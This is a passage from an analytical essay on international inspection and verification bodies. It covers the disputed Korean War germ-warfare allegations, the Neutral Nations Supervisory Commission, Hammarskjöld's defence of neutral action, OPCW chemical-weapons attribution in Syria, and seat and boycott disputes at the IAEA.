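Leitenberg thinks the United States should have helped assemble a group of eminent specialists to write a detailed scientific assessment. They could have compared disease records from before the war, collected insects in South Korea and set out what a proper investigation would require. They could not have settled what happened in the North without going there, but undecided governments would have had an assessment to compare with the commission's report of more than 600 pages. Washington mostly gave those governments denials and an argument about who had sat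 on the commission.

### The evidence of fabrication

In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published excerpts from a dozen Soviet documents, nearly all from the months after Stalin's death in March 1953. In the documents, former Soviet advisers in North Korea wrote that the North Koreans had prepared false areas of infection with Soviet help, obtained cholera bacteria from corpses, and set off explosions near the visiting scientists to frighten them into leaving. Another memorandum described the infection of two Koreans who had been sentenced to death.

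On 2 May 1953 the USSR Council of Ministers (1953) resolved to tell Mao Zedong that the accusations "were fictitious". It also recommended that China and North Korea reject the General Assembly's new inquiry as illegal, because the Assembly had voted for it without their participation. The procedural complaint was reasonable in itself, but the Soviet leaders proposed it to stop an investigation of a charge they now called false.

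Someone copied the documents by hand in the Russian Presidential Archive, so there were no photocopies, seals or signatures to check, and nobody outside knew how the copyist had chosen them. The advisers were writing for Lavrentii Beria, one of the contenders to succeed Stalin, who wanted to ruin a rival, Semen Ignatiev. Soviet security officials had a long record of extracting false statements for such purposes. The advisers' accounts also differ, as one wrote that the second foreign delegation never came to the prepared areas in North Korea, while another described the explosions that drove it away.

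Weathersby nevertheless judges the texts genuine, because they fit together in complicated ways and agree with other sources on names, dates and events. The Soviet leadership also acted on them by dismissing its ambassador in Pyongyang and telling its allies to end the campaign, which somewhat strained its relations with Mao. She does not believe their account of Moscow being misled, since Soviet officials up to Stalin had helped manage the affair.

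Later finds have strengthened her case. The Wilson Center has published a translation of a cover sheet, with a proper archive reference, which shows that the Soviet leadership discussed the allegations on 24 April 1953. The sheet lists notes by Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, both dated 21 April. Two documents in the 1998 set have the same authors and date.

Wu (1997), who headed the health department of the Chinese forces in Korea, writes in *The Bacteriological War of 1952 is a False Alarm* that the Chinese leadership sincerely believed a bacteriological attack had taken place, at least at first. When soldiers found fleas and flies on the snow in January 1952, his laboratory cultured the specimens and found no dangerous bacteria. The fleas were snow fleas, which appear naturally in winter. Weathersby similarly thinks that frightened field commanders made a mistake, and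 that Mao carried on with the campaign after he learned of it. An early visit by outside scientists might have been useful to a government that was honestly mistaken, but once officials had begun to plant evidence, they could not safely let in an impartial team.

Other evidence points the same way. By Leitenberg's account, the United States produced no biological munitions between 1945 and the end of 1951. It then made only a wheat disease, which nobody accused it of using in Korea, and it had no germ weapon for use against people until late 1954. In 2002 American and Chinese researchers analysed some 200 anthrax samples from Chinese collections and found only native Chinese strains, even in samples that China had attributed to American attacks. The captured airmen who confessed all retracted when they got home, but their statements are weak evidence either way, since they confessed in captivity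 and retracted in front of their own government.

Some writers still defend the accusation. Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman did so in a book published in the same year as the Soviet documents. *On the Biological Warfare "Hoax" Thesis* calls the documents forgeries, and a reply to Wu on the website Age of Transformation questions whether his memoir is authentic. CounterPunch (2021) draws on 28 declassified American documents about intercepted communications, which record how North Korean and Chinese forces responded to apparent germ attacks. Such messages can show that the forces believed they were under attack, as Wu also says, but not that they were right. Most Western scholars reject the charge, according to East Carolina University, and the evidence for fabrication now seems much stronger than that for an attack. China and North Korea have never withdrawn the accusation.

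The boycott kept the Red Cross out of North Korea for the whole war, but the committee kept its work elsewhere. Its tasks came from conventions that sixty-one states had signed, and no single government could cancel them.

### Two members from each side

The armistice of 27 July 1953 took the opposite approach to composition by letting each side nominate two of the four members of a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. Jonsson reports that the UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. Poland and Czechoslovakia had communist governments allied with Moscow, but the agreement could still call them neutral because it defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea.

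The armistice forbade either side to bring in reinforcements. Each could replace worn-out weapons, but only with the same number of the same type. The commission was to check compliance at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, and to investigate reported violations elsewhere. Its twenty inspection teams had equal numbers of officers from the two pairs of countries and no chairman with a casting vote.

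Suppose the UN Command reports that aircraft parts have entered North Korea by a railway that avoids the agreed ports of entry. The Swedish and Swiss officers on a team want to examine the station, but the Polish and Czechoslovak officers say the report is baseless and the team should stay where it is. With the vote tied two to two, the team either does not go or sends back two contradictory reports, and each government believes the one from its own nominees.

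Something like this happened in the North. Time, which was strongly hostile to the communist side, reported that the Polish and Czech members obstructed inspections wherever violations were taking place, while the teams moved freely in the South. *Arms Inspection In Korea*, a more sober New Zealand newspaper article from June 1956 on Papers Past, supports the main point. It reports that the Swedish member told the UN in 1954 that there had been no control in the North "for many months". Sweden recommended abolishing the commission the following year. The UN Command had nominated Sweden, so Pyongyang could discount its testimony, but Sweden had little to gain by exaggerating because it wanted to abolish the commission it served on.

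South Korea also wanted the commission abolished. *Bericht über die Tätigkeit der Schweizerdelegation in der Neutralen Überwachungskommission* (von Graffenried, 1956), a report by the head of the Swiss delegation, describes how Seoul pressed harder for this in the winter of 1955–56, sometimes fiercely attacking the Polish and Czechoslovak members. Sweden sought a less drastic solution by negotiating with China about moving the teams into the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land between the two armies. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1956) records that the Swedish ambassador said in January that China's foreign minister had thanked Sweden for its efforts.

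By May only three teams remained on each side, and the United States told its allies that the commission should go, according to Papers Past's *Korean Truce Supervision*. The UN Command then ordered the teams out of South Korea. Papers Past's *Expulsion in Korea* reports that the communist side offered to accept a temporary withdrawal if it could still send inspectors to the South periodically. The UN Command rejected the offer on 4 June.

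Although the UN Command had complained about obstruction, it was the side that formally expelled the inspectors. It did so because the North was building up its air force without effective checks, while inspectors in the South made it harder for the UN Command to do the same. The communist governments had prevented the commission from working on their own territory, but they wanted to keep it because it still restrained their opponents. Each side's opinion of the commission depended largely on how much the inspections were restricting it at the time.

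Inspections ended in 1956. Dodis, the research centre for Swiss diplomatic documents, says the commission's role since then has simply been to be present. Even that became difficult when the communist governments of eastern Europe fell. Czechoslovakia split at the start of 1993, and North Korea refused to accept the Czech Republic in its place. Poland, no longer communist, had to leave the northern side in 1995. North Korea had valued the two countries as friends, and the armistice provided no way to replace them when they stopped being friendly.

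Sweden and Switzerland still keep officers at Panmunjom, the meeting place on the armistice line. *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission*, a history on a website for collectors of Korean War medals, says that the commission monitors troop levels and large American–South Korean exercises in the South. It may also interview North Koreans who cross the line about whether they want to go back. Poland still attends its meetings. Until 2014, the members opened the door of their conference hut towards the North to show that a new report was ready. They stopped because North Korea called it an "offensive gesture".

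### Khrushchev's three heads and Hammarskjöld's reply

In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed extending the principle of balanced membership to the top of the UN. He wanted to replace the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states, who would have to agree before the UN could act. Diplomats named the plan the troika, after the Russian three-horse carriage. It grew out of a dispute over the Congo, where Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld was directing a UN force and Moscow accused him of serving the West. In February 1961, after the killing of the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba, the Soviet Union demanded Hammarskjöld's dismissal and broke off relations with him.

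The American journalist Walter Lippmann interviewed Khrushchev and reported his view that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". The argument for the troika is fairly strong if one accepts this. Governments at the UN often agree only on vague instructions, so the official who carries them out has to use judgement. If that judgement always serves one camp, the other camps need someone in the office who can stop him.

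Hammarskjöld answered in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961). The Security Council had told him to assist the Congo's central government, which then split into rival groups with different foreign backers, and he conceded that whatever he did was bound to offend somebody. He also accepted that officials have sympathies and ideals, but he thought they could keep these from influencing their actions, as judges must. Two weeks later he told journalists that "there is no neutral man, but there is, if you have integrity, neutral action".

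Hammarskjöld relied on more than character. He said an official should look first to the UN Charter, international law and earlier decisions, and should report back and seek guidance whenever possible. He also consulted governments privately and used advisory committees whose members held opposing political views. He warned against filling much more than a third of the staff with officials on short loans from their governments, because their future careers would depend on pleasing people at home.

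He had Washington in mind as well as Moscow. In 1952 and 1953 American authorities had investigated the loyalty of US citizens on the UN staff. The UN replied that dismissing someone on a government's suspicion alone would amount to taking orders from that government, which the Charter forbids. In 1945 most member states had rejected a proposal to let governments approve the appointment of their own nationals.

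The lecture is less convincing when Hammarskjöld says that if integrity brought an official into conflict with some interest, the conflict was a sign of his neutrality. It may be, but a biased official can say the same, and a government that suspects bias needs evidence it can check.

The germ-warfare inquiry is a problem for both men's arguments. If nobody can be neutral, then Needham's commission deserved no more trust than the Red Cross, yet the Soviet Union had circulated the commission's report at the UN as the work of scientists free from preconceived ideas. The difficulty for Hammarskjöld is that the commission's members wrote that they had guarded continually against "political, ethical or emotional influences", and some of them probably had, but they still endorsed a charge that rested largely on planted or misunderstood evidence. To act neutrally, they would have needed control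 over how the samples reached them as well as good intentions.

The supervisory commission is the nearest thing to a trial of Khrushchev's plan. Giving each side its own members put Swedish and Swiss officers in North Korea, where the Red Cross had never been allowed to work. But it also let the inspected side stop an inspection. Members from a third group might have broken ties if a majority could decide. Khrushchev's troika required all three heads to agree, so a third member would only have added another possible veto.

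A commission of genuinely neutral countries might not have done better. North Korea would probably have refused to admit one, and both armies wanted to rearm no matter who was monitoring them. Hammarskjöld's principles would have guided the Swedish officers' conduct at a railway station in the North, but would not have helped them gain access to it.

Most UN members did not want the troika. Hammarskjöld objected that many states would not want to be labelled as belonging to one of the three groups. He died in a plane crash in September 1961, and that November the Soviet Union accepted a single successor, U Thant of Burma, a country outside both blocs. Under the Charter, each permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for Secretary-General. Hammarskjöld had explained at Oxford that the UN's founders limited this veto to the appointment and rejected a three-year term because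 they wanted to protect the Secretary-General from pressure by any one government. The Soviet Union could therefore block a candidate it distrusted, but it did not get the veto it had wanted over the Secretary-General's daily decisions.

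## Chemical weapons inspectors and findings that Russia and Syria rejected

In Syria, the accused government kept outside investigators away from the evidence, as the accusers had done in Korea some sixty years earlier. Russia, Syria's main ally, supported it. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) still blamed Syrian forces for a series of gas attacks. The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and its successor let the investigators in, so it is now possible to compare some of the organisation's earlier claims with what Assad left behind.

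### What was used and who used it

The OPCW has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, since 1997. Its 193 member states meet every year in a Conference and elect 41 states to an Executive Council. The inspectors work for a permanent secretariat in The Hague. Syria joined in 2013, under international pressure, after a nerve-agent attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held Ghouta.

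As reports of gas attacks continued, the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission. The mission could establish whether a chemical had been used as a weapon, but it could not name who was responsible. The OPCW eventually did both for an attack near a field hospital in the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The OPCW (2022) first reported that an industrial chlorine cylinder had been used as a weapon there. In January 2026, a separate OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder.

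Establishing that chemical weapons were used mostly requires chemistry and medical evidence. To establish who used them, investigators also need to know which aircraft were flying, where they took off and who commanded them, and the accused government holds much of that information. A state can accept a laboratory's measurement and still reject the conclusion about who was to blame.

At first the UN Security Council controlled attribution. In 2015 it created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify perpetrators "to the greatest extent feasible" (OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2016). The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks in at least three places. It also found that rebels had used sulphur mustard once on a small scale, according to TRT World's *Chlorine likely used in February attack in Syria's Idlib*. In a reply circulated by the United Nations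 (2016), Damascus said it was still reviewing flight plans and did not need chlorine weapons.

The Mechanism then found Syria responsible for an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, recounts how Russia vetoed an extension of the Mechanism's mandate in November 2017, after which the Mechanism closed.

### Attribution by majority vote

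Russia had no veto in the OPCW. On 29 May 2018 Britain and 11 other countries asked for a special session of the Conference, and more than 64 countries approved the request, according to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018). Britain proposed that the secretariat identify who carried out attacks in Syria when the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical use was at least likely and the Mechanism had not reported on them. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, records that members defeated five amendments and passed the proposal on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions.

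The proposal needed a two-thirds majority, and Reuters' *Russia Envoy* (2018) describes the margin as easy. The 82 votes in favour were 77 per cent of those cast for or against, but would have been only 62 per cent, short of two-thirds, if abstentions had counted. The states that voted for the new power made up 42 per cent of the membership.

Russia objected that attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW", according to AOL's *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure* (2018). The objection has some force, because states that had joined a largely technical body now belonged to one that assigned blame. The majority relied on the treaty's text, which makes the Conference responsible for overseeing the ban and reviewing whether members comply. It is hard to review compliance without asking who used the weapons. But the text does not settle whether the Conference could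 assign that task to the secretariat, and the treaty's supporters and critics could both read it in good faith.

The new Investigation and Identification Team establishes facts but cannot convict anyone, and the member states still decide whether a state has broken the treaty. Russia and its allies tried to curb the new power in November 2018 and lost by 82 votes to 30. They also challenged the organisation's budget, which usually passes by consensus, so members had to vote on it for the first time, Reuters (2018) reported.

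The team began work in June 2019. In its first report, in April 2020, it blamed the Syrian air force for dropping sarin bombs on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017 and a chlorine cylinder on the town's hospital on 25 March. Syria and Russia denied that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons and accused insurgents of staging attacks, according to TRT World's *Syrian regime air force behind chemical attacks, OPCW team finds*.

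Although the team had limited powers, its report led the Executive Council in July 2020 to give Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Russia, China and Iran voted against, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria’s Rights*. Syria kept its membership and all its duties, and could still attend meetings and submit documents.

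### How laboratories check one another

Russia, China and Iran have kept their laboratories in the OPCW's testing system. In January, the OPCW (2026) published the team's fifth report, on Kafr Zeita, with annexes that describe how the system works. When inspectors take or receive a sample, they code and seal it and start a written record of everyone who handles it, known as the chain of custody. Staff at the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands check the codes, descriptions and seal numbers against that record. They then split the sample into portions and pack these with positive controls, which contain a known chemical, and negative controls, which should not contain it.

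The OPCW analyses the controls and sends a set of samples and controls to each of two outside laboratories it has designated for such work. Each laboratory checks the seals again, follows written instructions for the analysis and continues the custody record. If both find the same chemical, a mistake or dishonesty at one of them is unlikely to explain the result. If a laboratory finds sarin in a negative control, something has contaminated its work. If it misses the chemical in a positive control, its failure to find anything in the real sample is weak evidence that the chemical is absent.

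Control samples can also confuse people who see only part of a report. In April 2018 Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, read aloud from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. The laboratory had detected BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and Lavrov suggested that this was the poison, rather than the nerve agent Novichok. The OPCW explained that it had put the BZ in a control sample, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026).

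A laboratory earns designation through proficiency tests, in which it must identify undisclosed chemicals that the organisers have added to samples. In the latest test, the 58th, a Brazilian navy laboratory received a B. It reported seven added chemicals, but the OPCW (2026) gave it credit for only six because its data on one were insufficient.

To qualify, a laboratory needs accreditation to an international quality standard and must have entered at least three of the last five tests. Its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B. A laboratory that falls short may be suspended or lose its designation, and either way receives no more real samples until it qualifies again. It must also explain in writing what went wrong and how it has fixed the problem, or the OPCW excludes it from the next test. Designated laboratories volunteer to help run the tests, according to the OPCW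 (2025).

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them under suspension in March. Five belong to states that voted against suspending Syria:

- Russia's Laboratory for the Chemical and Analytical Control of the Military Research Centre
- Russia's Central Chemical Weapons Destruction Analytical Laboratory
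- a laboratory at China's Research Institute of Chemical Defence
- a laboratory at China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences
- Iran's Defense Chemical Research Laboratory

All five had A grades in their three most recent tests. Judging by the published grades, the four suspended laboratories were Japan's, Poland's, Romania's and one of India's two, so the grading does not seem to favour the OPCW's political supporters. The list covers only environmental samples such as soil and metal. Laboratories that analyse blood or tissue need a separate designation.

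A designated laboratory may not receive samples from a disputed attack, because the Director-General chooses where to send them. The report on Kafr Zeita does not name the laboratories that examined the evidence. Anonymity may protect them from pressure, which is a reasonable concern given that Russian agents tried to hack the organisation's Wi-Fi in April 2018. But it prevents outsiders from knowing whether a laboratory in a sceptical country ever checked a Syrian sample.

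### Samples from places the inspectors could not reach

Splitting a sample cannot show where it came from, as Joseph Needham's commission had found in China. Russia and Syria stressed this weakness, objecting that OPCW investigators worked from a distance and relied on material others had collected, with no unbroken chain of custody from the site. Syria was partly responsible, because Assad's government refused to let the attribution team into the country. But the chain of custody did have a gap, as the Kafr Zeita cylinder did not reach the OPCW until 12 April 2017, more than six months after the attack.

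For such material, the team looks for photographs, video and testimony that connect it to the site. At Kafr Zeita it also looked for physical traces that would have been hard to fake. The rust on the cylinder's neck contained seven times as much chloride as the rust on its body, which fits gas escaping from the top. A compound that forms when chlorine reacts with the yellow paint was 21 times as concentrated at the neck. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack showed that the broken brass valve had turned red-brown, as brass does when exposed to chlorine gas. Corrosion later hides that colour, so the team ruled out a cylinder from an earlier attack. Only one national forensic laboratory analysed the brass, so this evidence lacked the usual second check.

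A ballistics expert estimated that the cylinder hit the ground at 120 metres per second. The nearby slopes were no more than 30 metres high, and an object that falls 30 metres reaches only about 24 metres per second, so pushing the cylinder off the ridge could not have caused the damage. Another expert ran more than 40,000 simulations to find the heights and speeds at which an aircraft could have dropped it.

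The evidence that the cylinder came from an aircraft is stronger than the evidence about whose aircraft it was. Twenty witnesses said they saw or heard a helicopter, and the rebels had no crewed aircraft. But Russia was flying the same type of helicopter in Syria that year, and Russian and Syrian forces jointly controlled the airspace over the town. The team blamed Syria because witnesses, documents and satellite images pointed to Syrian helicopters at Hama airbase, and it found nothing that pointed to Russian ones. It could not authenticate recordings of the alleged pilot's radio conversations or establish who gave the order.

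It also cited a pattern of similar attacks by Syrian forces. Three of those examples came from its own earlier reports, so they would do little to persuade a government that had rejected those reports.

Assad's government had argued that a chemical attack on an open valley would have been militarily pointless, and blamed its opponents for staging such incidents. The team tested several staging scenarios and found no evidence for any of them. But it never visited Kafr Zeita, even after the new government offered access. Security and logistical problems prevented a visit, and experts advised that little useful evidence would remain after so many years. The complaint about remote investigation therefore still applies to this report, although the team could examine the cylinder itself.

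### The dissent over Douma

The most damaging criticism came from two former OPCW inspectors and concerned the investigation of an attack that killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets in response to the attack. In March 2019 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon.

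Ian Henderson, one of the two, had studied two gas cylinders from the scene and thought it more likely that they had been placed by hand than dropped from the air. That would suggest rebels had staged the attack. Brendan Whelan, the main author of an early draft of the mission's report, later accused the OPCW of manipulating the evidence to reach a conclusion it had already chosen.

One of their complaints is about a consultation with German military toxicologists that the OPCW's final report did not mention. According to *‘Highly Protected’*, an article by Mate in The Grayzone, which takes the dissenters' side, the toxicologists told the OPCW in June 2018 that the victims' sudden collapse and rapid foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine poisoning. Mate quotes a later legal submission in which the OPCW acknowledged leaving confidential information from toxicologists out of the published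 text. The omission prevented readers from weighing the advice, though it does not show that anyone staged the attack.

The OPCW replied that Whelan and his colleagues had agreed in writing to the shorter interim report it published in place of his draft. It said Henderson's study concerned responsibility, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate, and told him to pass it to the new attribution team. Al-bab's writer, a strong critic of the dissenters, finds these answers persuasive.

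The reply to Henderson is less convincing than the reply to Whelan. Whether a cylinder fell from the sky is a physical question, but where only one side has aircraft, finding that it did almost identifies the culprit. The mission had come close to identifying one in its 2018 report on Saraqib. It found that an impact had released chlorine from cylinders and recorded witnesses who described a helicopter, but it did not say who was responsible.

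In February 2020 an OPCW inquiry found that both men had deliberately broken confidentiality rules. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, called their conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". Whelan took his case to the tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, which hears staff disputes at international bodies. It found that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him 20,000 euros. The tribunal did not decide what had happened in Douma, and Whelan (2026) concedes that the ruling "isn’t an absolute win".

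In January 2023 the OPCW's attribution team blamed at least one Syrian helicopter for the Douma attack, which contradicts Henderson's conclusion. But the OPCW was still reviewing a case in which its own conduct was at issue. It could probably have limited the damage to its credibility in 2019 by publishing the toxicologists' advice and Henderson's calculations, without identifying confidential sources, and explaining why it disagreed with both.

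### What Syria's new government has shown

In February 2025 Syria's new leaders accepted all the OPCW's mandates, including its mandate to identify who used chemical weapons (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*). Inspectors have since found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Assad's government had never declared. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. Asharq Al-Awsat also reports that Damascus has given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents on the old programme.

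These finds confirm that Assad's declaration was incomplete, as the OPCW had said for years. AP (2026) reports that his government admitted to 26 sites and that the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more. The finds are less useful for establishing who carried out particular attacks, since an undeclared bomb in a warehouse does not show who dropped a chlorine cylinder on Douma. In September 2025, Syrian officials supplied original documents for the Kafr Zeita case, the first time Syria had cooperated with an attribution inquiry. No discovery published since Assad's fall appears to contradict the team's earlier findings.

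The new government is not neutral either. President Ahmad al-Sharaa led the offensive that removed Assad, and his government has good reason to want Assad's forces blamed. Weapons that inspectors can examine themselves are better evidence than the government's statements, and the old records will be most useful where inspectors can compare them with evidence they already had.

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other countries co-sponsored. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete everything the Council had demanded in 2020 first. Syria had not done so, and 19 of the 26 issues that the secretariat had raised about its declaration remained open. In November 2025, however, the Conference had made an exception that let the Council take Syria's progress into account. States that had opposed the suspension, including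 Assad's former defenders, could support ending it without accepting the attribution findings.

### What Russia refused and what it kept

Russia lost its own seat on the Executive Council in 2023, when it received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed. It failed to regain the seat in each of the next three years, with 51 votes in 2025 and 46 on 24 November 2026, according to *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency TASS. Poland and Estonia won the two seats for eastern Europe.

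According to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026), Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with the same military and political commitments would now hold more than a third of the Council. His concern has some substance, because a bloc of that size could stop any decision that needs two-thirds of the members. But Russia lost its seat because other members declined to elect it, not because it left in protest. Its war in Ukraine, where Kyiv accuses its troops of using chemical weapons, may have influenced them more than Syria did.

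Russia remains a party to the treaty and a member of the OPCW, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. On 23 November 2026, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior announced that the organisation would suspend some operations from 1 December because members owed it 20 million euros, almost a quarter of its annual budget. Life.ru, the Russian outlet that reported this, did not say which members were in arrears, so the debt cannot be counted as part of a boycott.

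Access depended on what the OPCW was investigating and on who governed Syria. Assad's government let the Fact-Finding Mission work in Douma in 2018 but never admitted the attribution team. That team gained access only after rebels overthrew the government, since neither persuasion nor suspending Syria's vote had secured it. By then, the team had already published four attribution reports without access to the country.

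Russia never accepted the findings against Syrian forces, and it also disputed the Fact-Finding Mission's conclusions on Douma. It kept participating in the laboratory system, probably because doing so has few drawbacks for Moscow. An A grade certifies that a Russian laboratory can identify a chemical, which is useful to Russia, and it does not commit the government to accept anyone's account of who used the chemical.

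## The atomic energy agency: walkouts over seats and accusations of bias

Finland's president would like an AI body to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Two governments that wanted opposite things from the agency have boycotted it. In 1982 the United States stopped attending and paying after a vote against Israel. Since the war of June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors out of its most important nuclear sites. The agency, founded in Vienna in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, are compulsory for states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without nuclear weapons.

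### Seats for the most advanced

All the agency's members meet once a year in a General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 of the 35 members: the ten states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, and the most advanced state in each region that has none of those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22, mostly by region, for two-year terms.

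*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces this formula to talks in 1956 among 12 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. Communist governments held only three of the 23 seats on the first Board, though a test of technical advancement gave Moscow and Washington seats that did not depend on their popularity. Other members could outvote the Soviet delegate, but they could hardly deny that his country was advanced in nuclear technology. This guarantee was probably one reason both powers accepted the formula.

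In 1961 the Soviet Union accused the West of having an "automatic voting majority" and suggested dividing the Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, much as Khrushchev wanted to divide the UN Secretary-General's office. It never formally proposed this, and it supported a modest enlargement that Iraq and Mexico had negotiated. By 1970 it was defending the "political balance" of the original formula against a larger Western-backed expansion. The Soviet Union lost that vote 54 to 9, with 13 abstentions, but stayed in the agency.

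China's arrival caused even less trouble. In 1984 the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to add a designated seat for China, although members had been arguing about the elected seats for seven years.

The formula has worked less well for weaker states. India warned in 1956 that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a "colonial situation". Africa and the Middle East formed a single region, and the conference repeatedly failed to elect African candidates. In 1962 the Board let Ghana and Tunisia attend without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". The share of members with a seat has also fallen, from 23 out of 60 in 1957 to 35 out of about 180 today.

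Members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board to 43, but two-thirds of them must accept the change before it takes effect. By 2025 only 68 had accepted it, and growth in membership had raised the number required to 120. The conference must also approve, by a 90 per cent majority, a list that assigns every state to a region. Arab states had objected in 1998 to placing Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group, and Mayhew found some governments unwilling to admit that a draft list exists. Twelve states still belong to no group and so cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan tried to join a group for about thirty years before the Far East group admitted it in 2025.

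No one has found a neutral way to measure which states deserve designated seats. A working group tested six formulas in 1988 and reported the "futility" of relying on any single factor. The outgoing Board therefore still judges which states are most advanced, and Iran has complained since 2015 that the Board's membership perpetuates itself.

### The vote on Israel's credentials

In June 1981 Israel bombed a research reactor in Iraq, a country that had accepted the agency's inspections. The agency's members suspended technical aid to Israel and threatened to suspend its membership rights in 1982. In a December 1981 assessment held by the National Security Archive (1981), American officials wrote that an outright suspension would have forced the United States to leave the General Conference and reassess its participation.

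The conference rejected suspension, which required a two-thirds majority, on the morning of 24 September 1982. That afternoon, the last of the session, it turned to credentials, the documents that show a government has authorised its delegates. Iraq proposed rejecting Israel's, which required only a simple majority. It argued that Israel had annexed the Golan Heights and Jerusalem and could not legally represent the people living there.

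According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983), the vote on Iraq's proposed change to the resolution was 40 to 40, with six abstentions, so the president of the conference announced that it had failed. Madagascar's delegate then said that he had been present and wanted to vote in favour. The agency's legal director advised that a state should not lose its vote over a defect of form, and the president accepted this. The United States appealed against the ruling and lost by 40 votes to 37. The conference then approved the amended resolution by 41 to 39, with five abstentions, and the British, American and Italian delegations left.

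Iraq could point to a precedent, since the conference had previously rejected South Africa's credentials. According to a United Nations record, one of Iraq's defenders later denied at the UN that Iraq and the non-aligned states were politicising the agency. The procedural objections were stronger. France, which did not walk out, objected only that the conference had accepted a vote after announcing the result. Denmark complained that the decision amounted to suspending a member by a simple majority. The final resolution received 41 of the 80 votes cast for or against it, short of the 54 that a two-thirds majority would have required.

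The vote had little practical effect on Israel, because the session closed that evening and Israel was still a member. The United States responded by curtailing its presence in the agency and suspending its contributions while it reassessed its participation, according to another United Nations record. The country normally paid about a quarter of the regular budget. Congress also made payment conditional on an assurance that Israel could participate fully.

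Inspections continued, but a speaker at the UN that autumn regretted that the agency was in the news for the controversy rather than its work. The boycott ended too soon to show how the agency would have coped with a permanent loss of American funding.

In February 1983 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, confirmed that Israel remained a fully participating member. President Reagan then lifted the boycott, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (5)* (1983) reported on 24 February. Blix could give this assurance because the conference had refused to suspend Israel's membership. It gave Washington what it wanted without requiring the states that had voted against Israel's credentials to reverse their decision.

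The threat of another boycott remained useful to Washington. In October 1982 the International Telecommunication Union also considered excluding Israel, but rejected the idea after the American secretary of state threatened a walkout and the withdrawal of funds, according to JTA's *State Department Pleased That Itu Rejected Move to Suspend Israel* (1982). When some states again challenged Israel's credentials at the atomic energy agency in 1983, the American delegate said the United States would suspend its participation if the credentials were rejected, an IAEA record shows.

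Iran has since used this history against the agency. According to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, its diplomats cited declassified American documents in June 2026 and accused the United States of shielding Israel after 1981 by threatening the agency's budget.

### Iran and the war of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June.

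The agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, says the agency stopped inspections when the bombing started and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it.

According to Dawn, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, for an "absolutely biased report". He said Western governments had used the report to write the resolution, and Israel had then used the resolution as a pretext for war. Grossi had recently said there was no hard evidence that Iran was actively developing nuclear weapons. Baghaei replied that Grossi had said this too late.

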